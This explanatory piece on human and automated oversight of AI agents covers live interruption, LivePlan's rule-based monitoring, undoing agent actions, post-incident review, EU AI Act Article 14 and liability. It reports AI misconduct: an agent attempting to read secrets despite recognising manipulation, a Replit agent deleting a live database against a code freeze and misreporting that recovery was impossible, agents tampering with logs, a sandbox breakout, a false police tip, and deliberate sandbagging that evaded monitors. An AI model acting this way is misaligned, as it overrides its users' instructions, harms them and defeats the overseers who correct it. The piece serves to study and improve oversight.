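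They also caution that the agent may not act on its safety check. Claude once recognised a manipulation attempt in its reasoning but still tried to read the secrets, and the harness blocked the calls. A self-check can reduce how many dangerous actions an agent attempts, but the harness still has to stop the rest.

### Watching and interrupting

A person watching an agent can respond to its plan as it changes. Magentic-UI shows the agent's actions live, and the user can pause it, change the remaining steps or take control of its web browser. The agent can also ask for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt users as little as possible, and they note that there is no clear data on when interrupting is worthwhile.

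Watching agents becomes harder when one person supervises several. Magentic-UI lets users run many tasks at once, and Mozannar and colleagues think the main limit on doing this is people's ability to oversee them all. An agent can also finish an action before a person has read what it is about to do.

Software can watch continuously and decide when to involve a person. AISI describes monitoring as a way to trigger either automated safeguards or human review.

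#### LivePlan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built a system called LivePlan that monitors agents repairing software. Their earlier work had measured how closely such agents follow a plan to navigate the code, reproduce the fault, patch it and validate the patch. LivePlan tries to correct them while they work:

1. The agent proposes an action, but the harness does not run it yet.
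2. A program with fixed rules checks the trajectory for ten warning signs.
3. If the sign is serious, such as submitting a patch without testing it, the harness blocks the action. If it is milder, such as spending a long time on navigation, the harness lets the action run.
4. In either case, the agent receives advice about its next step. This may be a standard message or, at most once every five steps, advice from a stronger language model.

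Liu and colleagues used fixed rules to detect problems because a language model asked for corrective advice may invent a problem. The table shows the percentage of faults that agents repaired with and without LivePlan.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, without | SWE-bench Pro, with | SWE-bench Verified, without | SWE-bench Verified, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.76 | 34.09 | 38.20 | 49.40 |
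| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.17 | 28.41 | 37.80 | 48.40 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.50 | 57.95 | 74.20 | 79.20 |

LivePlan added an average of $0.08 to the cost of each attempted repair. It also worked better than asking the stronger model for advice every five steps. On SWE-bench Pro, agents using LivePlan failed 11 times on faults they had previously repaired, compared with 44 times for agents advised every five steps. In one case, the adviser told an agent that had already found the fault to keep exploring. By the time the adviser suggested a patch, the agent had decided to give up.

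In nearly all of LivePlan's own failures, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that the advice was correct but the agent did not follow it properly. In one run, the adviser identified all five changes the repair needed, but the agent later reversed one and submitted an incomplete patch.

The harness also stops blocking after five attempts in a row so the agent does not get stuck. This is reasonable for an agent that keeps repeating a search. If the same rule protected a customer database, an agent that kept trying to delete it would succeed on the sixth attempt. A harness that enforces a safety limit should instead end the run or call a person.

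LivePlan is good evidence that stopping an agent just before an action can improve its work. It is weaker evidence that stopping it can prevent misconduct, because LivePlan's rules cover the order and repetition of steps, not whether the agent has permission to take them.

### Undoing

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives.

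Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's account still had permission to delete the records. Without that permission, the command would have failed. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. People should therefore check what they can undo in the system that holds the backups rather than ask the agent that caused the damage.

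The simplest way to undo an action is to save a copy of the system beforehand and restore it afterwards, but this also undoes every other change made since the copy was saved. The shop's owner could put the connection limit back to 20 without losing anything, but restoring yesterday's copy of the database would delete today's orders.

Replanning makes it harder to undo one step, because later steps may rely on it. Suppose the agent raises the connection limit to 40 and then schedules more frequent stock updates to use the extra connections. If the owner restores only the old limit, the new schedule could slow the checkout even more than before. The owner would have to reverse both changes, and would need a record showing that the schedule depended on the higher limit.

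The agent also needs to be told what the person has undone. Its trajectory still contains the observation that the new setting is active, so it may keep planning as if the limit were 40. Magentic-UI addresses a similar problem by reminding users who take over the browser to tell the agent what they changed.

Restoring an agent's saved state doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. Magentic-UI regularly stores its agents' progress so that a user can resume a session later, but returning to an earlier point would not cancel a booking the agents had already made.

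### Reviewing afterwards

Reviewing a model's actions afterward cannot prevent the harm, but it can help people repair the damage and prevent a recurrence. To judge a change of plan, reviewers need to see both the commands and the observation that prompted the change. In the checkout example, they can't tell why the model moved from payments to the database without the log showing that payments were fast.

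Reviewers may also have to work from a record that the agents have tampered with, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not run it either. The investigators therefore could not change one part of the situation and see whether the model would still attack. Henry found no evidence that anyone had examined the model's internal activity during the incident, and notes that the methods for doing so are immature and tend to struggle with agents that reason at length. A developer could make later reviews more useful by keeping a secure copy of any model involved in a serious incident, along with logs that the model cannot edit.

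### Who is responsible?

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for problems
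- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. These rules cover agents only for certain uses, so one that repairs a shop's checkout would usually be exempt. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

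Article 14 does not require a person to approve every plan or action. A stop button would help with an agent that works for an hour, but not with a database deletion that takes a second. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that letting people edit and approve an agent's work is not enough to keep them from trusting it too much.

#### Accountability without monitoring

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinise. They wrote after the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department and another in which Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

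When Astra sandbagged by deliberately giving wrong answers, OpenAI's monitors often could not distinguish those answers from honest mistakes. If an agent did the same in a safety check, investigators might not know whether the developer had released an incompetent system or one that was working against its users. These failures need different fixes, and a court might reach different conclusions about what the developer should have foreseen in each case.

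The law can hold a company responsible for what its AI did without establishing why the AI did it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's business activities and rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves. The case did not involve agents, but similar reasoning could make it harder for a company to blame a user who had clicked "approve".

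This reply works best when the harm is visible and someone can trace it to a company. Anyone can read a false search summary. In the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. If an agent deliberately does poor work, nobody may ever notice, so the developer might never have to answer for it.

Existing law may not be enough even when the harm is known. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

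Henry instead replies that people sometimes fail to read evidence they already have. OpenAI's current system for monitoring reasoning was not running during the Hugging Face attack, although much of the agents' reasoning was readable. Better monitoring technology would not have helped unless someone had turned it on, and a developer in that position has a weaker excuse than one whose model produced no written reasoning.
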